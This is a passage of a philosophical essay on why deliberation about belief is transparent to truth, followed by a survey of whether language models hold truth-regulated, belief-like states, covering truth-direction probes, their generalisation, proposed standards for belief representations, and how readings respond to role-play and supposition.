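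But a permission seems too weak to explain transparency. When the walker concludes that the ice is a foot thick, the standard allows her to believe it but also allows her not to. If only the standard guided her, she would still have to decide whether to believe it, but according to transparency she has nothing left to decide once she has reached her conclusion.

Shah and Velleman anticipated a similar objection. They say that a person who deliberates about whether to believe that p is committed to forming the belief if it would be correct, and that this commitment supplies what the permission lacks. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answer that the explanation then depends on the person's aims as well as the norm. If she wants only to reach some belief or other, she might rule out a true one because it would upset her. If deliberation by its nature excludes such reasons, that nature explains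 transparency and the norm adds nothing to the explanation.

A defender could say instead that the standard leaves her only one option. The handout compares a chess player who wonders whether to move her bishop to g4. Finding that the rules allow the move does not settle whether to make it, since they allow other moves too. Belief would differ from chess if exactly one of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement were correct at any time, and she had to do one of the three. But people can suspend judgement for reasons unrelated to evidence. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof borrow an example from Jane Friedman, in which someone thinks it is morally corrupt to have any beliefs about Middle East politics. A rule that merely permits true beliefs does not forbid suspending judgement for that reason.

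Wald argues that even an obligation would be too weak to explain transparency. Suppose that a friend asks what you think of a terrible haircut. You accept a norm against lying, but you may still lie to spare your friend's feelings. You may even be convinced that the norm outweighs everything else, and lie out of weakness of will. But a person who has concluded that the ice is thin cannot give in to the wish for a pleasant walk and believe that it is thick. So if a norm explains transparency, it must be unlike the norms we know.

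These objections are persuasive against the idea that people follow a rule about belief as they follow a rule about lying. Shah and Velleman give a better defence in their notes, where they say that considering irrelevant questions does not count as deliberating about a subject. Someone who thinks only about what would be pleasant is not deliberating about what to believe, just as someone who thinks about whether snow is white is not deliberating about how to build a house. On this defence, transparency depends on what counts as deliberating about belief, not on whether anyone obeys a norm. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof would say that this makes the norm unnecessary.

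Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof keep the standard of correctness but deny that it is normative. A spanner meets the standard for a well-made spanner if it has certain features, and a parked car may meet or break the local parking regulations, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything. In the same way, true beliefs meet the standard for beliefs. If people happen to endorse this standard, meaning they have a favourable attitude towards it, they will try to meet it when they deliberate. Their endorsement is a psychological fact, and it can be stronger than any permission.

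### The biological explanation

Sullivan-Bissett argues that explanations of transparency that appeal to aims or norms run into trouble because both assume that believers *do* something to bring it about. If believers did, they could sometimes do otherwise. But they experience deliberation more passively, finding that only evidence moves them.

On Sullivan-Bissett's own account, an attitude is a belief because of its role in motivating action, roughly as O'Brien describes. Its connection with truth comes from the history of the creatures that have it. Sullivan-Bissett compares human belief-forming mechanisms to the mechanisms that change a chameleon's skin. The chameleon's mechanisms have the function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on, because earlier mechanisms of the same kind did this and so helped chameleons survive. Belief-forming mechanisms likewise have the function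 of producing states that match the environment, because people with true beliefs are more likely to get what they want.

This leads to two explanations of transparency. Certain brain structures make a deliberating person attend only to how things are, and natural selection favoured those structures because they lead to true beliefs. One might object that if true beliefs were selected for their usefulness, a deliberating person should ask whether a belief would be useful. Sullivan-Bissett replies that usefulness explains why people have these structures, but people do not consider it when they deliberate.

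If this is right, transparency is contingent. Shah denies that it is merely "a quirky feature of human psychology" and thinks the nature of deliberation requires it. Wald agrees that transparency is probably no accident. A creature that could settle what to believe by considerations it knew were irrelevant to truth could believe at will, which most philosophers think is impossible. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that another creature could deliberate about its beliefs differently, and thinks the debate can go no further on this point.

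Someone who wanted to keep the necessity could say that a state is a belief only if a mechanism with the function of tracking truth produced it. Sullivan-Bissett rejects this view because it would face the same problem that the fifteen-year-old world raised for Velleman's. Here the problem case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a dead tree that lightning happens to turn into an exact replica of a man.

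The biological account explains the passivity well, but it depends on brain structures that Sullivan-Bissett postulates and does not identify. It also has a version of the teleologist's problem. A preference for true beliefs should show itself whenever people form beliefs, but wishes affect many beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett suggests that the same mechanisms have a second function, producing beliefs that are useful without being true. But then we need to know why this second function never leads people to treat usefulness as relevant when they consciously deliberate.

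### Whether a theory of belief has to explain it

*Transparency belongs to action, not to belief* (2018) argues, more radically, that Shah and Velleman's claims about transparency do not support each other. The two hold that transparency is a feature only of deliberation. But deliberating is something that people do, so a theory of action should explain its features. Teleologists offer a theory of belief, so it does not count against their theory if it cannot explain transparency.

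This does not make the nature of belief irrelevant, however. People also deliberate about whether to suppose something, and that deliberation is not transparent. Since the activity is the same, the difference must come from what they are deliberating about. The criticism does show that a theory of belief need not explain transparency by itself. Steglich-Petersen's explanation, for example, combines a general principle about aims with a fact about how beliefs form.

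Transparency does not establish that the concept of belief includes a norm. Shah and Velleman may still need the standard of correctness to distinguish beliefs from other acceptances that respond to evidence.

### Two conditions for belief

On their joint view, calling an acceptance a belief involves both describing it as regulated for truth, at least to some extent, and applying the standard of correctness to it. They treat the two conditions as independent.

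Without the requirement of regulation, we could call a daydream a belief just by deciding to criticise the dreamer for its falsehood. Shah and Velleman think we may not hold a person to a standard that her mind shows no disposition to meet. Without the standard of correctness, we could not distinguish the belief that a column of figures adds up to 1,234 from the hypothesis that it does. The norm for hypotheses is more lenient, but a person who relies on it has to go on testing the hypothesis, and she goes wrong if she keeps it once it is evidently false.

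"Regulation by Truth and the Difference Between Belief and Supposition" also considers whether the standard of correctness for belief might be good evidence instead of truth. It rejects this because we have different methods for different subjects. We accept Pythagoras's theorem because of a proof, a diagnosis because of medical tests, and that the sun will rise because it always has. If a correct belief were one reached by the right method, there would be a different standard for each kind of belief. All of these methods are relevant because they help us get at the truth.

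The standard of correctness has its most distinctive role when the facts about regulation don't settle whether an attitude is a belief. Shah and Velleman imagine a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived at least some opportunities for disproof, so it may count as regulated for truth. But it may also be a fantasy he finds useful because it spurs him to work. They think no further fact settles which it is. He has to decide whether to hold the view to the standard of truth. If he does, he becomes disposed to check it and to give it up if his colleague turns out to be friendly.

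This rests on their view of what it is to apply a standard. They are expressivists about correctness: they think calling a belief correct or incorrect expresses acceptance of a norm rather than describing a further property of the belief. That is why they can say that the philosopher decides the matter rather than discovering it. According to the handout, Shah later adopted a realist view, on which there are facts about correctness.

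Practical considerations can affect such decisions. If you think there is a predator in the shadows, checking further may be dangerous, so you have reason to treat your view as a belief and act on it. If you think you have proved Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, overlooking a mistake would be serious, so you have reason to treat your view as a suspicion and keep checking. In these cases you already accept the proposition and are choosing how to classify your acceptance. By contrast, you can't choose to believe that a column of figures adds up to 3 because you like the number 3.

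A person's own report of whether he believes something or only assumes it is not decisive. Someone may say that he is only assuming that his medical results will be bad, to prepare himself for the worst. If he shows no interest in getting the results, we may suspect that he really believes it. Another man claims to believe that his cough is nothing serious, but keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer. We may doubt that he believes it, even though he goes out in the cold lightly dressed. Shah and Velleman think that without such contrary evidence we should defer to what people say about their own attitudes, out of respect for them as rational agents.

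### Sinhababu on undecided cases

Sinhababu (2013), in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, argues that applying a norm of truth does not help distinguish belief from other attitudes, even in undecided cases. He notes that Shah and Velleman strictly require only that the person attributing a belief apply the norm. But if attributors did not usually defer to the subject, whether someone else believes or imagines something would often depend on our own normative judgements. One observer might hold the philosopher's view to the standard of truth while another did not, though neither had learned anything about him. Sinhababu therefore reads Shah and Velleman as requiring, in practice, that believers apply the norm to themselves.

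Sinhababu then gives examples in which someone applies the norm without believing. Vera resolves never even to assume anything false. While arguing against a position she rejects, she gets carried away and assumes for a moment that it is true. She has broken her own rule, but she has not believed the position. In another example, you decide that it is unjust to imagine that someone loves you when she does not, and then get carried away by a vivid fantasy.

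Shah and Velleman can answer that a runaway fantasy is not regulated for truth, so it fails their other condition. This answer does not work against another of Sinhababu's examples, in which a man adopts the same rule, imagining that a woman loves him only if it is true, and keeps to it. His imagining follows the evidence, and he would regard it as a mistake if it were false, but it is still an imagining that he has in addition to his belief. Like the student who imagines the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as she can, he seems to satisfy both conditions. One could reply that his imagining follows the evidence only by following his belief. But Shah and Velleman would then have to add that regulation must be direct, which they do not say.

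Other examples involve people who have beliefs but do not apply the norm of truth. Priscilla is a pragmatist who thinks she ought to have whatever attitudes are most useful, whether or not they are true. Oliver has read that positive thinking reduces the risk of cancer, and has replaced the norm of truth with a norm of optimism. It would be absurd to conclude that neither of them believes anything.

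One might say that they still accept the norm of truth without realising it, since depressing evidence still depresses them. Sinhababu replies that if the way people form beliefs reveals the norms they accept, wishful thinking would show that they accept a norm permitting it. Shah and Velleman have a stronger reply in a note, where they distinguish failing to be a belief in a person's own eyes from failing to be one "in the eyes of the universe". Priscilla's acceptances respond to evidence, and other people can apply the standard of correctness to them, so she has beliefs even if she misunderstands what beliefs are. But on this reply her own norms make no difference to whether she has beliefs, which is close to what Sinhababu set out to show.

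His alternative is to look at what an attitude does. Beliefs combine with other beliefs in inference and with desires to produce action. People form them in response to what they perceive and assert them when they have reason to be sincere. We can apply these tests to the philosopher and his colleague. Would he tell a trusted friend that the colleague is an adversary? Would he avoid sending the colleague a draft, even if he needed comments? Would a generous review of his book change his mind?

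If the answers agree, the facts decided the case after all. If they conflict, he may be somewhere between believing and fantasising. Adopting a norm could change what he does next, because he would begin to check, but it is hard to see how it would change what he has been doing up to now. So in undecided cases the standard is best understood as a decision about how to treat an attitude in future, not as a way to find out what the attitude already was. Shah and Velleman concede part of this when they say that "belief", as psychologists use it to explain behaviour, probably just means truth-regulated acceptance.

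### Believers who lack the concept of belief

Shah and Velleman consider small children and animals in response to the objection that nobody could follow the standard of correctness. To know that the standard permits her to believe that the ice is thick, the walker would first have to establish that the ice is thick, and by then she would already believe it. They reply that she follows the standard simply by considering whether the ice is thick, using methods that she thinks lead to the truth, rather than by applying it to a truth she has already established.

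A deliberator must therefore have beliefs about her methods before she can deliberate, so her first beliefs cannot have come from deliberation. To have the concept of belief, she must also understand that some acceptances result from methods that lead to the truth. Toddlers and animals do not understand this, but Shah and Velleman hold that they can still be believers "unwittingly".

Suppose a dog trots onto a frozen lake, hears the ice crack, turns back and takes the path along the shore. If the dog accepted that the ice would hold, the noise seems to have ended that acceptance. An observer can test this, for example by checking whether a similar noise from the woods has the same effect and whether the dog avoids the ice the next morning. These tests don't require the dog to think about its own mind, so its acceptance can be regulated for truth, and observers can find out whether it is.

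Transparency is different, because it requires that the question whether to believe something give way to the question whether it is true. The dog cannot ask whether to *believe* that the ice will hold, so the absence of transparency is no evidence that it lacks beliefs.

Shah and Velleman complicate this slightly by allowing that someone can deliberate about what to believe without putting the question in those terms. A child who tries to work out whether the ice is thick, and means to make up her mind, is deliberating in their sense. But we can observe only a child thinking about ice. To observe transparency, we would need someone who understands the question about belief and finds that it turns into a question about the world. Even a child who answers "Should you believe that?" by talking about the ice might not show this, because she may have learned the phrase as another way of asking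 about the ice, which is how Steglich-Petersen thinks adults often use it.

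## Whether the criterion can apply to a language model

To test whether a language model has states regulated by truth, a researcher first has to find a state that could correspond to regarding a proposition as true. The main candidate is the position of a sentence's activation along a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

### How researchers find a truth direction

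Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, started from labelled examples. They collected thousands of short statements whose truth nobody would dispute, such as that a certain city is in a certain country, or that one number is larger than another. They ran the statements through models of the LLaMA-2 family, recorded the activation at the full stop of each one, and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

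θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones, and θ points from μ⁻ towards μ⁺. The method scores a new statement with activation x by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in θ, adding the products to get s, and converting s to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations of true statements average (1, 0.5) and those of false statements average (−1, −0.5), then θ is (2, 1). For a new statement with the activation (0.5, 1), the sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The logistic function turns this into about 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

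Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Logistic regression, the more usual method, looks for the boundary that best divides the two groups, but the direction it finds can tilt away from the truth direction if another feature of the sentences overlaps with it. The mass-mean probe classified statements about as well, and its direction had more influence on the models' outputs. When Marks and Tegmark altered activations along that direction, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

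Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a direction without using any labels. Their idea was that truth has to be consistent, since the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no. For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, they wrote one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group from its members, so that the probe could not simply detect the word "Yes". Then they searched for a direction that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that make this sum as small as possible:

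[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method answered 71.2 per cent correctly, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The method does not identify which end of the direction means true, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment was more accurate.

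### How far the directions generalise

A direction that works only on the sentences used to find it may have nothing to do with truth. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's training statements, such as "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. The probe's accuracy on common facts was over 80 per cent, but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the set included sentences with "not".

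*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fault lay in the models, not the probes. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, the smallest model. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. However, Bao and colleagues counted any result better than chance as a success, which meant an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, and perfect separation gives 1.

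They also ruled out the possibility that the probes create the direction themselves. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes do not simply respond to wording either. *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier given only the words. It reports that after training on comparisons of numbers, this classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, which is chance, whereas the probes had scored 0.97.

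Other results are less favourable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mean-difference probe that separated true from false statements about the locations of cities, but also gave high-confidence scores to statements that were neither. The probe could not reliably show whether the model did anything comparable to a person suspending judgement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that directions learned from simple facts transfer to other facts the model can recall, but much less well to counting, and hardly at all to multi-step arithmetic.

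There may also be more than one truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports directions that separate true from false in every domain tested. After the researchers removed the most general of these from the activations, they still found others that worked well in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. So models contain a good deal of information about which statements are true, but a researcher who has found one truth direction can't assume that it works in every domain.

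### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state should meet before we call it belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers have to test it on settled facts, since they cannot mark a model's answers to questions such as whether humans have free will.
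- **Coherence.** The readings should be roughly consistent with one another, and should work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". Rephrasing should make no difference, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The state should help to determine what the model outputs, in a role appropriate for belief.

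Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no probe should rely on just one of these standards. On any usable set of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can verify online, so a probe could be accurate by tracking either property instead of truth. Requiring coherence does not rule this out, because what most Westerners believe is also roughly consistent across negation. Use is hard to test because we don't know what else determines a model's output. For example, a liar and an honest speaker benefit equally from true beliefs but say different things.

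In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate.

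Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads especially encouraging. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies beliefs by a few core features of their role. But this conclusion is about propositional attitudes in general, which include supposing as well as believing.

### Whether a supposition could meet the standards

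Coherence does not distinguish belief from supposition, because the conditional probabilities inside a supposition obey the same laws as ordinary degrees of confidence. On the consistency score of Burns and colleagues, where lower is better, the supposition even does better than the belief. On Saturday the walker's confidence that the ice will hold is 0.90 and her confidence that it won't is 0.10, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.10², or 0.01. After the fisherman's news the figures are 0.47 and 0.53, and the score rises to 0.22. If she supposes that the ice will hold, the figures are 1 and 0, and the score is 0. A search for the lowest score would therefore select a state in which she ignores the fisherman's news over one in which she takes it into account.

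Uniformity doesn't help distinguish belief from supposition either, since people can suppose things about cities as easily as about numbers. The standard requires one method of reading to work across subjects, but not across frames. If it did work across frames, we would have found a counterpart of acceptance, not of belief.

Accuracy does a little more to distinguish belief from supposition. If the walker supposed whatever was useful to her, many of her suppositions would be false, so a state that is accurate about thousands of statements is unlikely to be supposition of that kind. But people can choose to suppose only what is true, and a state can be accurate without responding to evidence. A printed encyclopedia, for example, is accurate about most things but doesn't change when a country moves its capital.

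The standard of use might separate belief from supposition if we took "in a role appropriate for belief" to exclude states contained within a frame. But the usual test is to alter the state and see whether the output changes, and a supposition can pass that test too. If the walker had supposed that the ice was weak, her planning would also have changed.

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the same difficulty for policy acceptance in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. A mountain guide's policy of treating the ice as unsafe influences what she does and has to cohere with her other premises, and if she has many such policies, together they cover many subjects. Friedman and Duede say that many states would meet the criteria for both belief and policy acceptance. Only policy acceptances should vary with what is at stake, so the obvious test is to vary the evidence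 and the stakes separately. But they think that existing probes are too coarse for this and that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself.

Herrmann and Levinstein recognize that their four standards describe a model at one moment. They discuss how beliefs should change over time, with Bayesian updating as the main example, but leave open whether to add a fifth standard for such change, because researchers had few methods for comparing probe readings at different times. So the four standards don't cover how beliefs change, which is what Velleman's criterion is about.

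### Training and context

Evidence could regulate a language model's states in two places, its weights and its activations, which Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The weights are numbers, set by training, that encode what the model has learned. The activations last only while the model is processing a text. What the user types changes the activations but not the weights.

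In pre-training, a program gives the model the start of a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually comes next more probable. Suppose the passages include many reports of thick ice on a certain lake, and a probe afterwards classifies "The ice on the lake is thick" as true. If researchers then continued the training with reports of thin ice and the classification changed to false, this would show that the state the probe reads depends on texts that are evidence about the ice.

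But the program adjusts the weights for every copy of a text, even though a thousand copies of one careless report are no better evidence than a single copy. To show that truth-conducive processes regulate the state, and not mere repetition, the researchers would have to vary the two separately. They could train two copies of the model, one on a rumour that occurs a thousand times and the other on the same rumour plus ten reports by people who had drilled through the ice. If the second model's reading followed the ten reports, that would be much better evidence of regulation for truth than if it followed the number of repetitions.

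Even this would leave a problem, because developers usually fix a model's weights before people use it, and nothing a user says can change them after that. The stored state is rather like Sheryl's opinion about the farmer's market, which once followed the evidence and no longer can. The developers could resume training, but Helton requires a capacity that rests on mechanisms the believer already has. It seems more natural to say that the developers can revise the model than that the model can revise itself, though we might count the training program as one of the model's mechanisms.

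Within a conversation, evidence can affect a language model's activations while its weights stay fixed. For example, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers fed ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. An ideal observer could calculate from the symbols so far how probable each hidden state is, and the researchers call these probabilities the belief state. Linear probes recovered the belief state from the language models' activations at positions at least 15,000 tokens into the sequence (a token is a word or part of one). For each sequence, the researchers fitted the probes on 1,000 positions and tested them on another 4,000.

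The researchers used controls to check whether the activations carried only the probabilities of the next symbol. In a process called Mess3, no linear probe could distinguish the belief state from these probabilities, and the activations correctly showed nothing beyond them.

This is good evidence that activations can change with new information much as Bayes's theorem prescribes, but it isn't evidence of belief, despite the name. Somebody solving a puzzle that begins "Suppose that a machine has three hidden states" would calculate the same probabilities without believing that any such machine existed. Likewise, the walker's confidence that she would arrive by noon changed within a supposition.

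In one experiment, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the models to imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of their probe on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Wrong answers to other questions are no evidence about the real one, so a state regulated for truth should withstand them, and the state the probe detected did. But a state that nothing in the text could change would also have passed this test.

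Changes in the context also make discharge hard to identify. Herrmann and Levinstein note that standard models keep no memory from one conversation to the next. If a user convinces a model that the ice is thin, the model will be back in its original state for the next user. This could be discharge or mere forgetting. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to end the frame while the conversation continues, for example by finishing a story about thick ice and then asking about the real lake.

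Regulation in training and in context would be most convincing if they worked together. The walker's confidence depended on both her drilling and the fisherman's news. A model would resemble her if its training set the initial reading and new information then changed it in proportion to how good the evidence was. If a single sentence could overturn any amount of training, the reading would depend on the prompt as a supposition depends on the person who makes it. If no sentence could change it, the model would contain only a record of past evidence. Researchers have studied both possibilities, partly by implanting false facts in the weights.

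### Training rewards predicting text, not truth

Some critics think these tests are unnecessary. Murray Shanahan, for example, wrote that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". A model trained on many stories about flat earths gains nothing by knowing the shape of the earth if it can continue the stories.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer that we can't infer how a system works just from what it is rewarded for. Natural selection rewards organisms for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text, since much of what people write depends on how things are.

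The reply establishes that models may track the truth, but experiments have to establish whether they do. Some of Marks and Tegmark's results are useful here because their true negated sentences tended to be less probable than their false ones. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of their models, gave "France" as the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although the resulting sentence is false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for the negated statements about cities and −0.89 for the negated Spanish translations. A probe that only detected probable text would have misclassified most of these sentences. Yet probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities, both affirmative and negated, were 96 to 99 per cent accurate on the negated translations.

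That doesn't show that the model tracks truth rather than what people generally write in earnest, because the two coincide for nearly all the facts in such tests. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people may learn their common misconceptions. But people also learn many of their beliefs, including misconceptions, from what others tell them, and we still call these beliefs.

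The objection is stronger against the view that belief aims at truth because of its function. If training gives a model's states their function, one could argue that this function is to predict text, just as a biologist might say that the function of human belief is to help people survive. This makes no difference on the account favoured earlier, which does not consider the history of an acceptance.

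### Whose belief it is

A language model can write in the voice of a flat-earther or an astronomer, and the helpful assistant that answers a user's questions is arguably another character. So a state inside the model that responds to evidence may belong to the character and not to the model. Similarly, a reader of a detective novel can revise her idea of what the detective suspects whenever he finds a clue, without sharing his suspicions.

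Language models represent what characters believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes for the beliefs of a story's protagonist and of an all-knowing "oracle". Many attention heads carried accurate information about the oracle's beliefs. Most heads carried no information about the protagonist's beliefs, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers classified those beliefs with over 80 per cent accuracy.

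A more recent paper, Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), suggests how models keep such perspectives apart. Given texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red," models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Steele and colleagues traced this to two separate mechanisms, a slot that holds a value such as blue or red and a router that selects the frame the question is about. On the paper's web page, they report that they could use a slot found with questions about belief to change the answers to questions about reality. The answers moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way in three models, against 3 per cent for a baseline. When they did the same with the router, the effect on the other frame was at most 16 per cent.

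If this is right, the slot holds a content without an attitude. A researcher whose probe detects only "blue" in the slot would also need to examine the router to tell whether the model's text presents the cup as blue or only presents Anna as thinking so.

The frame of reality, however, is not the same as what the model believes. There is no cup, and "in reality" means only "in the story". The oracle's beliefs are also just facts of the story. A model that answers "red" may be like a reader who knows that the doctor committed the crime in a novel, without believing that any crime took place.

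Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot that its developers build from it. Truth directions would then belong to the model, whatever character it is producing, and characters would differ in how they use them. The objection would therefore be less damaging to claims about truth directions than to claims about belief, because on most theories belief requires both representation and dispositions to act.

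If a truth reading belongs to the model rather than the character, it should stay the same when the user asks the model to play a flat-earther instead of an astronomer, as long as the evidence is the same. If it changes with the character, we should attribute it to the character. Role-play experiments have tested whether it changes. Whatever the result, testing for revision can't by itself show whose reading it is, because the detective in the novel also changes his mind when he finds the gloves.

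### Behaviour first or representations first

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show whether a model has beliefs unless researchers also study its behaviour extensively. Besides their argument about policy acceptance, they point out that researchers choose the labels used to train a probe. The label "widely believed by experts" would fit almost the same sentences as "true", but a probe trained on it might give different results on other sentences. They compare studying probes to studying feathers. Nobody could discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds fly knows what to look for in a feather.

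They propose treating a model as a participant in conversations and observing it while varying its training, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. Researchers can learn a good deal this way without looking inside the model. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with several graded attributes, and compared the attribute a model reported as mattering most with the pattern of its choices.

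In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that deep facts about how a mind works are irrelevant to what it believes. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To have this belief is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. An alien with a completely different brain would share the belief if it shared these dispositions.

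Schwitzgebel thinks an entity without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer, since some of the dispositions involve such experience. For systems whose consciousness is in doubt, he introduces "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and related cognitive dispositions. A language model might believe* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs this when asked and often uses it when relevant to something else.

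Goldstein and Levinstein start with models' internal states. They survey theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. For instance, a model's activations carry information about the world, and changing them changes the output. They judge the evidence on action suggestive but inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason to study internal states. We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one will earn her a dollar if it happens. This test doesn't work on a model, which can't spend the dollar, but researchers can inspect and alter its every activation.

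That reason has weakened, since models now search the web, write and run code and send emails, as Friedman and Duede observe. So there is more behaviour to study than there was in 2024. But behaviour can mislead about the difference between belief and supposition. A model asked to play a reckless guide will consistently say that the ice is safe, and draw conclusions from that claim, as long as the role lasts. Schwitzgebel's requirement that dispositions hold "robustly, across a wide variety of situations" excludes this case, but only if researchers include situations in which the role has ended.

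Probes and outputs also disagree, but a right probe and a wrong output are not enough to show that the model holds one thing true and outputs another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of disagreement, which they call confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. They found that in many cases probes did better simply because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers.

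The dispute matters less for testing regulation than it seems to, because researchers can look for the effects of new evidence in a model's answers, actions and activations. If good evidence changed all three together and bad evidence changed none of them, Friedman and Duede's worry about the fragility of probes would be much weaker. If a probe's reading changed but the model's answers and actions did not, we would have reason to doubt that the probe had found anything like a belief.

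### What Shah and Velleman would still ask

On Shah and Velleman's view, a state that passed all of these tests would meet only the first condition for belief. Someone would still have to hold it to the standard of correctness. An observer could do this for a model, as for a toddler or a dog, if the state shows some disposition to meet the standard.

Researchers who train a probe on labelled statements apply the standard of truth to the probe rather than to the model. They label each statement true or false, choose the direction in the model's activations that best reproduces the labels, and count every departure as an error. If the probe classes a false sentence as true, either the model has made a mistake or the probe has misread the model. Only someone who already had reason to think that the probe was reading the model's beliefs could call the error a false belief.

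The standard would matter most for a state that might be only a hypothesis, such as an interim sum of 1,234. A model halfway through a calculation may carry a provisional total in its activations and replace it a few steps later. The replacement might correct a false belief, or it might just be the next step in a method designed to discard its first results. If a person were doing the sum, Shah and Velleman would usually defer to her account of which it was.

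A model's own account does not deserve the same deference without evidence that it reflects the state in question. Injecting a vector for one of two competing answers changes a model's prediction of which will dominate, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of self-monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this shows the injected state has effects, not that the model has access to it. Simple probes that used only information about the names in the question predicted the results at least as well as the models did. So if a model outputs "I am only assuming that the ice will hold", its words are one more piece of behaviour to compare with how the state responds to evidence.

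## How truth directions respond to supposition, fiction and role-play

Researchers can test how a truth probe responds to a frame by comparing its readings on text with and without the frame. For example, a probe for the walker's beliefs would have given 0.47 for the ice after the fisherman's news, whether or not she was planning her route, while a probe for what she was accepting would have given 1 until she folded up the map. So if a model's readings change with the frame, the probe has found at most a counterpart of acceptance.

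### Premises and conclusions

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how one sentence changes a probe's truth reading of a later one. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo, one of which was instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). Llama 2 dates from 2023 and OLMo from early 2024, so the results are only a starting point.

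One set of texts describes a picture that the model cannot see. The first line, the premise, labels a description such as "Four children are playing in some water" as correct or incorrect. The second line, the hypothesis, does the same for a claim such as "The children are wet." Another set uses school science questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern winter support "December" as the answer to when New York's days are shortest, and count against "June".

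Schouten and colleagues trained some of their probes on hypotheses alone, but premises still affected the readings. With the smaller Llama 2 model and the science questions, a mass-mean probe gave hypotheses an average reading of 0.49 without premises. The average rose to 0.71 after premises that supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.31 after premises that contradicted it.

That fits both revision and supposition, because someone who merely supposed the premises would draw the same conclusions from them. The texts also never withdraw a premise, so they don't test discharge or containment.

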